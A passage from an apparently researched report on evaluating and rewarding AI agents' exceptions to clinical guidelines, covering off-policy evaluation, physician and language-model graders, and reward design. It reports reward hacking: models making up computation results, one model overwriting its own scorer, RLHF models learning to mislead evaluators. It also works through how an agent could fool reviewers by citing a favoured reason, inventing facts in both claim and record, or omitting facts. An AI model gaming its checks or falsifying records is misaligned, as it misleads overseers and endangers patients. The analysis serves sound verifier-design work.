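Rhee also criticises three well-known papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, for not reporting fitted Q-evaluation. A learning algorithm's own predictions of how well its policy will do can be much too high, because it picks the treatments with the highest predicted value and so tends to pick those it has overestimated. In the stroke data, these predictions were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee suggests that published gains might shrink by a similar factor, but calls this speculative. The factor doesn't apply to the three papers, because by Rhee's account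 two of them used weighted importance sampling and the third used matching.

### Late outcomes and early substitutes

In the stroke registry, waiting longer for the labels made the problem worse. The uncorrected gain was almost twice as large at one year as at three months, and the patient's condition before treatment explained 75% of the variation in outcome instead of 70%. The outcome at one year matters more to patients, but longer follow-up doesn't remove the difference between those who got one drug and those who got another.

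Ending follow-up early also has a drawback, because it misses later deaths. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports results from VASST, a randomised trial of vasopressin in 778 patients that found no survival benefit overall. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those given vasopressin had died by day 28 and 35.8% by day 90, compared with 35.7% and 46.1% of those not given it. About a quarter of the 90-day deaths in this group happened after day 28, and a reviewer who checked at four weeks would have counted those patients as survivors. Counting only deaths in hospital, the main outcome in the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, misses even more deaths if patients go home or to a nursing home to die.

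More patients drop out as follow-up gets longer. Rhee's one-year analysis included 35,744 patients, a fifth fewer than the three-month analysis, which had already excluded the roughly 10% of patients with no disability score. These losses can bias the results if the missing patients differ from the rest, and Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* that patients who are getting worse are more likely to skip assessments. If a treatment leaves half of patients disabled, and half of the disabled patients but all of the others return their questionnaires, only a third of the returned questionnaires will show disability.

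Wei and colleagues propose using later records to fill in missing outcomes. A patient who skips a questionnaire may still have blood tests or a hospital visit that give clues to how they were doing. The method estimates how later records relate to outcomes, using patients who have both. It assumes that, among patients with the same current condition, treatment and true outcome, what happens later is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded. This assumption could fail, for example, if patients who miss a questionnaire also miss care that would have kept them well.

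Many researchers instead use early measurements that should predict the final outcome. An agent can then learn within hours, and a developer can treat the early reward as provisional and correct it once the final outcome is known. The reward in the vasopressin study combined deaths in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. On this measure, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The size of a point depends on the weights the researchers chose, so the difference can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

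Early measurements mislead when a treatment improves them without improving the outcome. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine. Both effects earn reward, so an agent trained mainly on such a reward would learn to start vasopressin early whether or not it saved anyone. VASST and another large trial, VANISH, roughly fit this pattern, since patients needed less norepinephrine but overall mortality did not fall. Kalimouttou and colleagues were therefore right to test their rule against deaths separately.

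A reward that includes an early measurement can also partly reflect how severe the illness was. Rhee added a penalty for patients who got clearly worse within 72 hours, which is more likely after a severe stroke. The penalty was meant to capture harm from treatment, but it raised the estimated gain from 0.0069 to 0.0101 and made the p-value far smaller. Rhee also defined the treatments from discharge prescriptions, which doctors usually write more than 72 hours after admission, so the deterioration usually came before the prescription. If a patient deteriorates because of bleeding in the brain, doctors may decide not to prescribe an anticoagulant for that reason, and the data will then link the lack of an anticoagulant to the deterioration.

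### Allowing for hidden confounding

Researchers can't measure an unrecorded factor, but they can ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, use the *marginal sensitivity model* for this. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that a patient with record *x* gets a treatment, and *e*(*x*, *u*) the chance once a hidden factor *u* is known as well. The model assumes that the odds of treatment differ by no more than a factor Γ (gamma):

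1/Γ ≤ [*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))] ÷ [*e*(*x*, *u*) / (1 − *e*(*x*, *u*))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2 and records suggest that 20% of similar patients get the treatment, the true chance for a given patient could be from 11% to 33%. The patient's importance weight could then be from 3 to 9 instead of 5.

Suppose 100 patients have the same record. Doctors treat 20, of whom 6 die (30%), and leave 80 untreated, of whom 32 die (40%). If there is no hidden confounding, treating everyone would lead to 30 deaths instead of 38. If Γ can be as high as 2, the 80 untreated patients might, if treated, have died at between half and twice the rate of the 20 who were treated, which is 12 to 48 deaths. Adding the 6 deaths among the treated patients gives a range of 18 to 54, so treating everyone could be much better or much worse than what the doctors did.

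In the worst case, the apparent benefit disappears when Γ reaches about 1.33, because the untreated patients would then have died just as often with the treatment as they did without it. A hidden factor that lowered some patients' chance of treatment from 20% to 16% and raised others' from 20% to 25% would be enough to do this.

Γ is hard to choose because the records contain no direct evidence about it. Hess and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or rules of thumb. For a given Γ, their method can also find the policy that does best in the worst case, or check whether a policy would beat standard care even in the worst case.

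They tested their method on data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Because the trial was randomised, they could check how well each learned policy would have done. Their method, with Γ set to 24, produced the best policy.

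By a rough calculation, though, a Γ of about 2 would have covered the confounding the researchers had introduced, if the four treatments were equally common. So the setting that worked best did not show how much confounding there was, and the researchers could identify that setting only because they had a trial to check against. Anyone with ordinary hospital records has to choose a value of Γ without such a trial.

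Exception claims can require a very large Γ. If doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with a certain record, but to only 5% of those who have also had a serious fall that the database doesn't mention, Γ has to be about 76. The resulting range would include almost any death rate. The best remedy is to record the reasons for exceptions in a form that researchers can use. Once a fall is recorded, it is no longer a hidden factor, and researchers can compare patients who fell and got the drug with those who fell and did not.

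### From a policy to a single claim

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value is an average across patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* notes that decisions about fluids and vasopressors in sepsis matter a great deal on average, but their influence on any one patient's outcome is "largely unknowable".

The average can also hide differences between groups. Rhee found almost no overall gain, but in one analysis the estimated treatment effect was 4.6 times as high in severe strokes as in mild ones. Rhee treats this as a reason to run a trial, which is sensible because the other estimates proved so unreliable. If the difference is real, many deviations could be justified even though the average gain is near zero.

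To test an exception claim this way, researchers must first state it as a policy, such as "follow the guideline, except for patients who have fallen three times in the past year". If the records include falls, and doctors treated some of these patients and not others, researchers can estimate the exception's average effect. That estimate would be useful evidence of whether the exception was justified in advance. But a doctor who claims an exception usually has several facts about one patient in mind, and each fact added to the policy leaves fewer similar patients to learn from.

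Suppose the records are good enough to show that an agent's exceptions prevent two deaths for every 100 patients. As in the hypothetical anticoagulant trial, this is a net figure, so some exceptions may have killed patients. If the developer labels all 100 exceptions "justified" because the policy is better on average, the agent will receive the same reward for any exception that killed a patient as for one that saved a life.

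## Doctors and language models grading medical AI

Someone still has to read the case to judge a single claim. Companies that build medical AI already pay doctors to grade what language models write about patients, and they increasingly use other language models as graders. These grades show what problems labels for exception claims would have, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

### Where doctors split on HealthBench

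HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test language models. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, for example about when to send someone to an emergency department. To find out how well graders agree, OpenAI had physicians read a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and mark whether the reply met it.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

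They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two graders who marked at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, only a little above Goldman's average of 0.31 for peer review. It is far below the kappas near 0.9 for overridden drug alerts, but those reviewers were mostly checking facts. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria call for a value judgment, according to a majority vote of three language models.

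Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts among its sources. Differences in the physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4%. Another 15.8% came from the criteria, since some are easier to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% means that a physician one standard deviation stricter than average passed only about 7 percentage points fewer replies than an average one. That is a much narrower spread than Forster and colleagues found among physicians judging adverse events. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the rate of splits fell by 0.06 points. Replacing the harshest and most lenient doctors would therefore do little to reduce this disagreement.

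The unexplained 81.8% of the variation includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad replies that both graders noticed, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the individual case. They describe it as noise in the physicians' judgment. The share of disagreeing pairs gives a rough way to separate the two parts. About 22% of pairs disagree, and half of that, 0.11, is the variance within a case. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of all the variation, and agreed differences between replies make up a little under a quarter.

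Very little predicted which cases graders would disagree on. Disagreement rates did not differ reliably between any two of the 26 medical specialties. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models that used the meaning of the full text did no better than chance. A developer who wanted to send only the contentious exception claims to a second reviewer would have trouble identifying them in advance.

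### Borderline replies and missing facts

Graders disagreed most often on replies of middling quality. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of favourable verdicts from the same graders, and mixed verdicts allow more disagreement than nearly unanimous ones. When they left the case in question out of the measure, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3% of it. Exception claims are probably borderline more often than ordinary replies, since people tend to file them when the guideline and the patient's situation suggest different actions.

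For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians agreed on whether the conversation involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Graders split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context and ambiguous wording together raised the odds of a split by a factor of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference (1.01, 0.82 to 1.25). The physicians also labeled some conversations for whether they contained enough context. By that measure, missing context raised the odds by a factor of 1.56, so missing context alone may not double them.

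Doctors grading replies agree just as well when medicine has no clear answer, possibly because they can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Two reviewers might likewise both call a deviation reasonable because nobody knows which treatment is better. But *Profiling quality of care* found less agreement about conditions with weaker evidence, so this result may not carry over from grading replies to judging treatment.

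Graders may also have disagreed more when facts were missing because they had different views on how many questions a good reply should ask, rather than because they lacked the facts themselves. When a conversation lacked context, graders probably had to judge whether the reply asked for it, and they split more often on criteria about seeking context (30%) than on any other group of criteria. The categories in the table explain only 3.4% of the disagreement, so most of it would remain even if every conversation were complete.

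Still, it takes little effort to record facts that a reviewer would otherwise have to guess. The note "repeated falls" leaves out why the 82-year-old woman fell, whether she hit her head, whether she had ever bled, which other drugs she was taking, what her doctor told her about strokes, and what she wanted. One reviewer may imagine a frail woman with a previous head injury, and another a woman who trips over a loose rug. An exception claim should include these facts, the guideline and edition that the decision departed from, and anything important that the decision maker did not know at the time. An AI agent can record all this more easily than a busy doctor, because it doesn't get tired.

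The HealthBench physicians graded replies in conversations. They did not judge whether departing from a guideline was right for a particular patient, so their rate of disagreement is only a rough guide to how often a developer should expect reviewers of exception claims to disagree.

### Replacing the doctors with models

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested whether language models can stand in for physician graders. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight language models then scored the same answers using the same rubrics. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale or within 10% on the other scales.

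The table compares the physicians' agreement with each other to the best result from three commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.

| Task the answers came from | Physicians with each other | Closest model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Writing up a consultation | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
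| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes the models look better than they are, because it shows the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. On structured diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. A developer who chose Claude for its results on emergency patients would have had a poor grader for structured diagnostic reasoning. The shortfall was largest on managing patients, the task most like judging a treatment decision, though it was smaller when measured by kappa.

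Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and on three of the five tasks that agreement matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other. If this approach also works for exception claims, a hospital could train a verifier on a few dozen well-reviewed cases.

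However, a useless grader can still have high raw agreement. Buckley and colleagues gave rare scores extra weight in training. Without this weighting, kappa for consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while raw agreement stayed about the same, because the model gave the most common scores more often. The risk is greater with exception claims. The panel in Persell's study approved 93.6% of the claims it judged, so a model that approved every claim would agree with the panel 93.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

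The rubrics can also give high scores to answers written from very little of the case. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case, then had PrecepTron score its answers. On four of five management questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after seeing 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer, and on three of them ten tokens were enough. The questions often contained key details, which may explain part of this. But if an answer can earn most of the points before the patient's particulars appear, the rubric can't be testing whether the answer fits them. A justified exception depends on those particulars, so a rubric for exception claims would have to give few points to an answer that would suit any patient with the same diagnosis.

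### Deciding whether evidence applies to the patient

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether an exception to a guideline was justified. Its Chinese-language test links every medical criterion to a passage in a guideline or other source. The ten models tested answered at least 97.5% of questions about guideline content correctly, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the points when they had to interpret real laboratory reports.

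Knowing a guideline is evidently much easier than applying it, but the scoring explains part of the gap. Many criteria required the model to name its source, although the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit. Similarly, a doctor who follows one respected guideline can appear to have deviated if the reviewer uses another.

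The automated grader was checked against three physicians on 1,296 judgments about one model's answers. Its kappa against the physicians' majority vote was 0.86. When each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, the average kappa was 0.81.

Physicians agreed least about *evidence application*, which means judging whether a piece of evidence fits the case and using it to reach a conclusion. Their individual kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and the grader's was 0.70. Zhao and colleagues caution that the grader's higher figure doesn't show that it is better than the physicians, because the right verdict was often ambiguous. A reviewer of an exception claim has to make essentially the same kind of judgment, and it is the kind for which both doctors and models have the least reliable standard.

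### Why matching the doctors isn't enough

These studies use the rate at which physicians agree with each other as the target for a model. This makes sense if physicians' mistakes are independent. Suppose two doctors agree on 78% of cases because each is right 87% of the time and they make mistakes independently. A model that also agrees with each doctor 78% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of them, must be right about 87% of the time.

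Doctors share training and habits, so they can make the same mistakes, and a model that learns from their verdicts learns those mistakes too. Suppose a panel reviews 100 exception claims, wrongly accepts 30 that cite repeated falls, and gets the rest right. A model that copies the panel perfectly agrees with it on all 100 claims but repeats its 30 errors. A model that judges every claim correctly agrees with the panel on only 70, so a developer who picks the model with the higher agreement will choose the less accurate one.

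Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians whose scores it was trained on, and that it doesn't re-examine their clinical judgments. They suggest using this to compare groups of physicians by training a separate grader on each. If a grader trained on cardiologists rejected a claim and one trained on geriatricians accepted it, the developer would learn that the label depends on specialty.

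### Testing judges on known errors

One way to test accuracy is to use cases with a known answer. Software engineers do this by putting bugs into working programs to see whether their tests find them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the idea to AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system.

Ghafouri started with 193 correctly completed runs and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six openly available language models then judged the originals and the copies separately. Ghafouri scored each judge by subtracting the share of originals it flagged from the share of faulty copies it flagged. A judge that flagged everything would score 0, and a perfect judge would score 1.

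The results depended mainly on how much the judges could see. In the table, each row adds something to the row above it.

| What the judge saw | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| What the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
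| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges given only the answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. They did much better when given the data from the record. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a clinical value.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, even when judges could see everything. The average judge flagged 49% of them, compared with 93% of wrong doses and 98% of wrong patients. Ghafouri read the explanations behind 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

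This matters for exception claims because the reason given in a claim is a reported fact. If an agent writes that a patient has had a brain bleed, the verifier has to notice if the record doesn't show one. The study suggests first checking the facts against the record, without showing the verifier the agent's argument, and then considering whether the reason is good enough. Simple software can help check the facts. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught 70% of the misreported values, and the checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97% of all errors. Adding more judges helped much less, because they largely made the same mistakes.

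Medical training did not guarantee that a model would catch dosing errors. MedGemma, a medical version of the general-purpose model Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, about five in eight would be.

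A more basic limitation for exception claims is that no run in the study left out a drug for a good reason. Leaving one out when a laboratory result was below the treatment threshold always counted as an "ignored observation" error. The judges could therefore score well by treating every departure from the rules as a mistake. The 6% false-alarm rate applies only to runs that followed the rules, and nobody knows how often the same judges would flag a justified deviation.

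### A verifier that checks each step against a guideline

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a system that builds guidelines into the verifier itself. GLEAN finds guidelines relevant to an agent's conclusion and has a language model rate each of the agent's steps against them. The model is instructed to be strict and to answer yes only if the step is both supported by the patient's information and consistent with the guideline. It should answer no if, among other things, the step "violates guideline recommendations".

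GLEAN uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the step's rating, *s*. It converts each rating to log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which are positive when the rating is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. It then adds up the log-odds, counting the last step in full, the one before it at half, the one before that at a quarter, and so on. A formula fitted to 100 runs with known results turns the total into a probability that the agent's conclusion is correct.

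GLEAN works well for its intended purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested it on agents diagnosing three abdominal diseases from hospital records. When GLEAN chose one of an agent's 16 attempts at each case, accuracy rose from 52% to 77% for one agent and from 59% to 78% for another. Three clinicians who used it to review 50 runs rated its usefulness 4.67 out of 5.

But the test concerned diagnosis, where a correct conclusion usually fits the guideline for that disease. A treatment decision can be correct and still deviate from the guideline. Suppose the 82-year-old woman had a brain bleed last month and an agent withholds the anticoagulant. The guideline GLEAN retrieves recommends the drug for women with three points or more and doesn't mention recent brain bleeds. The ratings below are invented, but the calculation is the one GLEAN uses, applied to a single guideline.

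| Agent's step | Rating | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates her stroke score | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Finds the bleed on last month's brain scan | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Withholds the anticoagulant | 0.05 | −2.94 | 1 | −2.94 |

The total is −1.1. If the fitted formula left it unchanged, the decision would have a 25% chance of being right. If the agent had ignored the scan and prescribed the drug, the last step might have been rated 0.95, for a total of 4.8 and a probability of 99%. The verifier would therefore give the higher score to the agent that prescribed an anticoagulant to a woman who had just bled into her brain.

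The problem may be the choice of guideline, since one on brain bleeds might have supported the agent. GLEAN can look for another guideline when it is uncertain, and may well accept this decision as a result. But it uses the lowest rating for each step as well as the average, so the first guideline would still count against the agent. Many real exceptions also rest on a combination of facts that no guideline covers.

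### What would let the verifier accept her exception

The verifier needs the exception claim with the scan report attached, along with any guidance on the reason given, in this case anticoagulants after a brain bleed. It also needs a different rule. GLEAN requires each step to be consistent with the guideline, and its instructions don't mention exception claims, so even a well-documented one would fail.

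A better rule would treat a conflict with the guideline as the start of the review. The verifier would first check the stated reason against the patient's record. If the record supports it, the verifier would assess whether the guideline's recommendation was meant for patients to whom that reason applies, and whether there is evidence that the reason changes the balance of benefit and harm. It could then answer "justified", "unjustified" or "uncertain", and pass uncertain claims to a doctor.

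Under this rule, the woman with the recent bleed would probably get the label "justified". If her doctor had withheld the drug only because of repeated falls, the reason would be true, but NICE has considered it and does not accept it on its own, so the label would be "unjustified". If the agent had invented the bleed, the claim would fail at the first check.

Zhao and colleagues already use something like the second check when they write their test questions. To justify a criterion, their reviewers must confirm that the cited guideline fits the patient's age, other illnesses and medication. Software marks any criterion that doesn't fit as an "applicability mismatch". The same check could work on an agent's decisions, but it depends on the kind of judgment their physicians agreed on least.

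### Rewards built from guidelines

A guideline can also enter earlier, while a model is still learning. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, present a training method called GUIDER. The model writes out a sequence of clinical considerations and then a final answer. Its reward is

*R* = *A* + 0.2 × *A* × *P*

where *A* is 1 if the final answer matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* measures how closely the written sequence resembles sequences derived from guidelines.

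Bhatt and Zitnik designed the reward this way because they found that a model could follow guidelines more closely and still answer less accurately. On a test of cancer cases, a model trained to imitate both guideline sequences and answers scored 71.3 for adherence and 64.0 for accuracy, while a model trained on answers alone scored 53.1 for adherence and 78.0 for accuracy. GUIDER scored 73.5 for adherence and 82.5 for accuracy. GUIDER also compares the model's sequence with several guideline sequences, because different guidelines can lead to the same decision through different steps.

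That flexibility applies only to how an agent reaches the target answer. If the target answer for the 82-year-old woman is "start an anticoagulant", an agent that prescribes one gets a reward of at least 1, while an agent that withholds it gets zero, however good its reason.

The simplest remedy is to change the target. If doctors who reviewed her case set the target to "withhold the anticoagulant", the justified deviation would earn the main reward. The smaller term would still favour reasoning worded like the guideline, because GUIDER measures resemblance by counting shared words, and a sequence derived from the guideline might never mention a brain bleed. A developer could add sequences for known exceptions or drop the term for cases with a claimed exception. Either way, someone has to decide beforehand which patients are exceptions, so the reward depends on the same disputed human verdicts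 it might seem to replace.

### A test that nobody in these studies ran

These six studies cover reply quality, diagnostic accuracy, use of evidence and error detection. None of them labels exception claims made by an AI agent, so a verifier could do well on all six while rejecting every justified deviation.

Ghafouri's method could be adapted to fill the gap. A researcher would start with cases where doctors agree that withholding the drug was right, like that of the woman with the recent brain bleed. The researcher would then make two altered copies of each case. In her case, the first copy would omit the bleed from both the record and the claim, so the deviation would have no good reason. The second would keep the bleed in the claim but omit it from the record. A good verifier would accept the original and reject both copies. A verifier that rejected all three would only be enforcing the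 guideline, and one that accepted the second copy would be trusting the agent's claim without checking it against the record.

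## A worked example of rewarding an agent's exception claims

In this hypothetical example, an AI agent recommends treatments at a group of hospitals and has filed 1,000 exception claims. A reviewer's labels determine the agent's reward. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Unjustified claims before training | 3.1% |
| Unjustified claims after training | 30% |
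| Unjustified claims that the reviewer flags | 80% |
| Justified claims that the reviewer wrongly flags | 10% |

The 3.1% is the share of doctors' claims that Persell's panel rejected, and the other figures are round numbers. The average physician in the study by Forster and colleagues had corresponding rates of 64% and 17%, which are worse than this reviewer's.

### How many flags are right

| Per 1,000 claims | Before training | After training |
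|---|---|---|
| Unjustified claims | 31 | 300 |
| Unjustified claims flagged | 25 | 240 |
| Justified claims flagged | 97 | 70 |
| All flags | 122 | 310 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 77% |
| Unjustified claims that pass | 6 | 60 |

Before training, the reviewer flags about 122 claims, of which 25 are unjustified. A developer who penalised the agent for every flag would punish about four good decisions for each bad one. With the averages from Forster and colleagues, only one flag in nine would be correct.

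If training raises the unjustified share to 30%, the share of flags that are right rises to about 77%, but only because there are more unjustified claims to find. The reviewer is no better at finding them, and about ten times as many get through.

### Why training could make the claims worse

The reviewer accepts 90% of justified claims and 20% of unjustified ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled how a language model learns from a checker that makes random mistakes like these. In the training method it studied, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The result depends on the share of good answers the checker accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts, a difference called Youden's *J*. If *J* is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and the checker's mistakes only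 slow this down. If *J* is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, bad answers take over.

The hypothetical reviewer has a *J* of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent should learn to prefer justified claims to unjustified ones. But for many patients no deviation is justified, and the agent must choose between following the guideline and filing an unjustified claim. If following the guideline earns no reward, a claim with a 20% chance of acceptance is still worth filing. The share of unjustified claims could therefore rise a lot even if the reviewer's mistakes were random.

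Random grading mistakes do fairly little damage in experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. When they reversed 20% of these groups, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score after training without errors, though the confidence interval allowed a loss of almost three points. Reversing the results of individual attempts seemed to hurt more, and that is closer to what happens when a reviewer errs separately on each claim.

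Slower learning can also lead to a worse final result if training stops early. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports scores from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. The model scored 20.8 with no grading errors. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots, which a model can learn to use. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on long sums with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound arithmetic, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model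 wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended mainly on how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour went with right or wrong answers. Rare behaviours that went with wrong answers tended to die out, while common ones took over. "Repeated falls" is probably a common reason in the medical records that such an agent learns from, so citing it is among the behaviours at risk of taking over.

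The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. In another experiment, the checker accepted sums that were close to the right answer. Accepting near misses on only one side of the answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it led to fewer wrong acceptances at first. Likewise, a reviewer who is lenient only about withholding drugs might do more harm than one who is lenient about both withholding and giving them.

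Suppose the hypothetical reviewer misses 20% of unjustified claims because they accept every claim that cites repeated falls but catch all other unjustified claims. On the first 1,000 claims, the reviewer catches 25 unjustified claims and misses 6, which looks just like random error. But the agent gets no reward for other bad reasons, so training teaches it to cite falls. If it later files 300 unjustified claims and 270 of them cite falls, the reviewer catches only 30, or 10%. The reviewer also wrongly flags 70 justified claims, for a total of 100 flags. This is fewer than the 122 at the start, so a developer who tracked the number of flags would think the agent had improved.

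In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with medical answers. They rewarded a model according to GPT-4o-mini's grades and had three stronger models check those grades. On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83% of criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

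Some of that rise could have occurred because the model ran out of real improvements, making mistakes a larger share of its new credits. But with a better grader, which had agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Exception claims often have two parts, such as "she has had a brain bleed, and it makes the drug too dangerous for her".

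Human reviewers can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training models to win human approval raised approval much more than correctness. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, largely because wrong answers had become more convincing.

Nobody had trained the doctors in Persell's study to get claims past a panel. If a reviewer caught 80% of their bad claims, that would show how well the reviewer spots ordinary mistakes. But the bad claims an agent still makes after training are the ones reviewers tend to miss, so a developer should measure the catch rate repeatedly during training, on the agent's latest claims.

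### When the agent writes the record

The reviewer can check a claim only against the record. If the agent also writes the notes, it can put an invented brain bleed in both the claim and the notes, and the reviewer will see that they match.

This problem predates AI. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. The observers could confirm only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the physicians recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they recorded examining. The observers may have missed some of the rest, but a reviewer who read only the notes would have credited the physicians with everything they recorded.

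An agent in training has a stronger incentive, and it can adjust its notes over thousands of cases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. An agent that can edit the patient record can likewise change part of what determines its score.

The reviewer therefore needs facts from sources the agent can't change, such as laboratory results, pharmacy records, a radiologist's signed report and the patient's own account. These sources also help reveal omissions. An agent can make a claim look better by leaving out that the patient took an anticoagulant for years without trouble, and the reviewer won't discover this by checking only the facts the agent stated. An agent that writes the notes could also avoid filing a claim by changing a detail so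 that the guideline seems to recommend the agent's intended action.

### How large the penalty has to be

Reviewing every claim is expensive, so suppose the developer audits a random share *q* and accepts the rest automatically. The agent receives a reward *b* for each accepted claim. The audit catches a share *s* of the unjustified claims it examines, and for each one caught, the agent receives a penalty *P* instead of *b*.

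An unjustified claim has a probability *qs* of being caught, so its expected reward is

(1 − *qs*)*b* − *qsP*.

If following the guideline earns nothing, unjustified claims stop paying when this is below zero, which means

*P* > *b*(1 − *qs*) / (*qs*).

If the developer audits one claim in ten (*q* = 0.1) and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones (*s* = 0.8), *qs* is 0.08. The penalty then has to exceed 0.92*b* / 0.08, or 11.5*b*. If the developer audits every claim, the penalty only has to exceed 0.25*b*.

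The formula gives the right penalty only if the value of *s* is accurate. When the agent in the example learned to cite falls, the catch rate dropped to 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed 99*b*. Even a penalty that large wouldn't deter false claims about falls, because the reviewer never catches them.

Rewarding the agent for following the guideline reduces the penalty needed. If following it earns 0.5*b*, an unjustified claim has to be worth less than that, and the penalty threshold falls to 5.25*b*. But if following the guideline earns as much as an accepted claim, the agent never has a reason to deviate.

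### What the penalty costs honest claims

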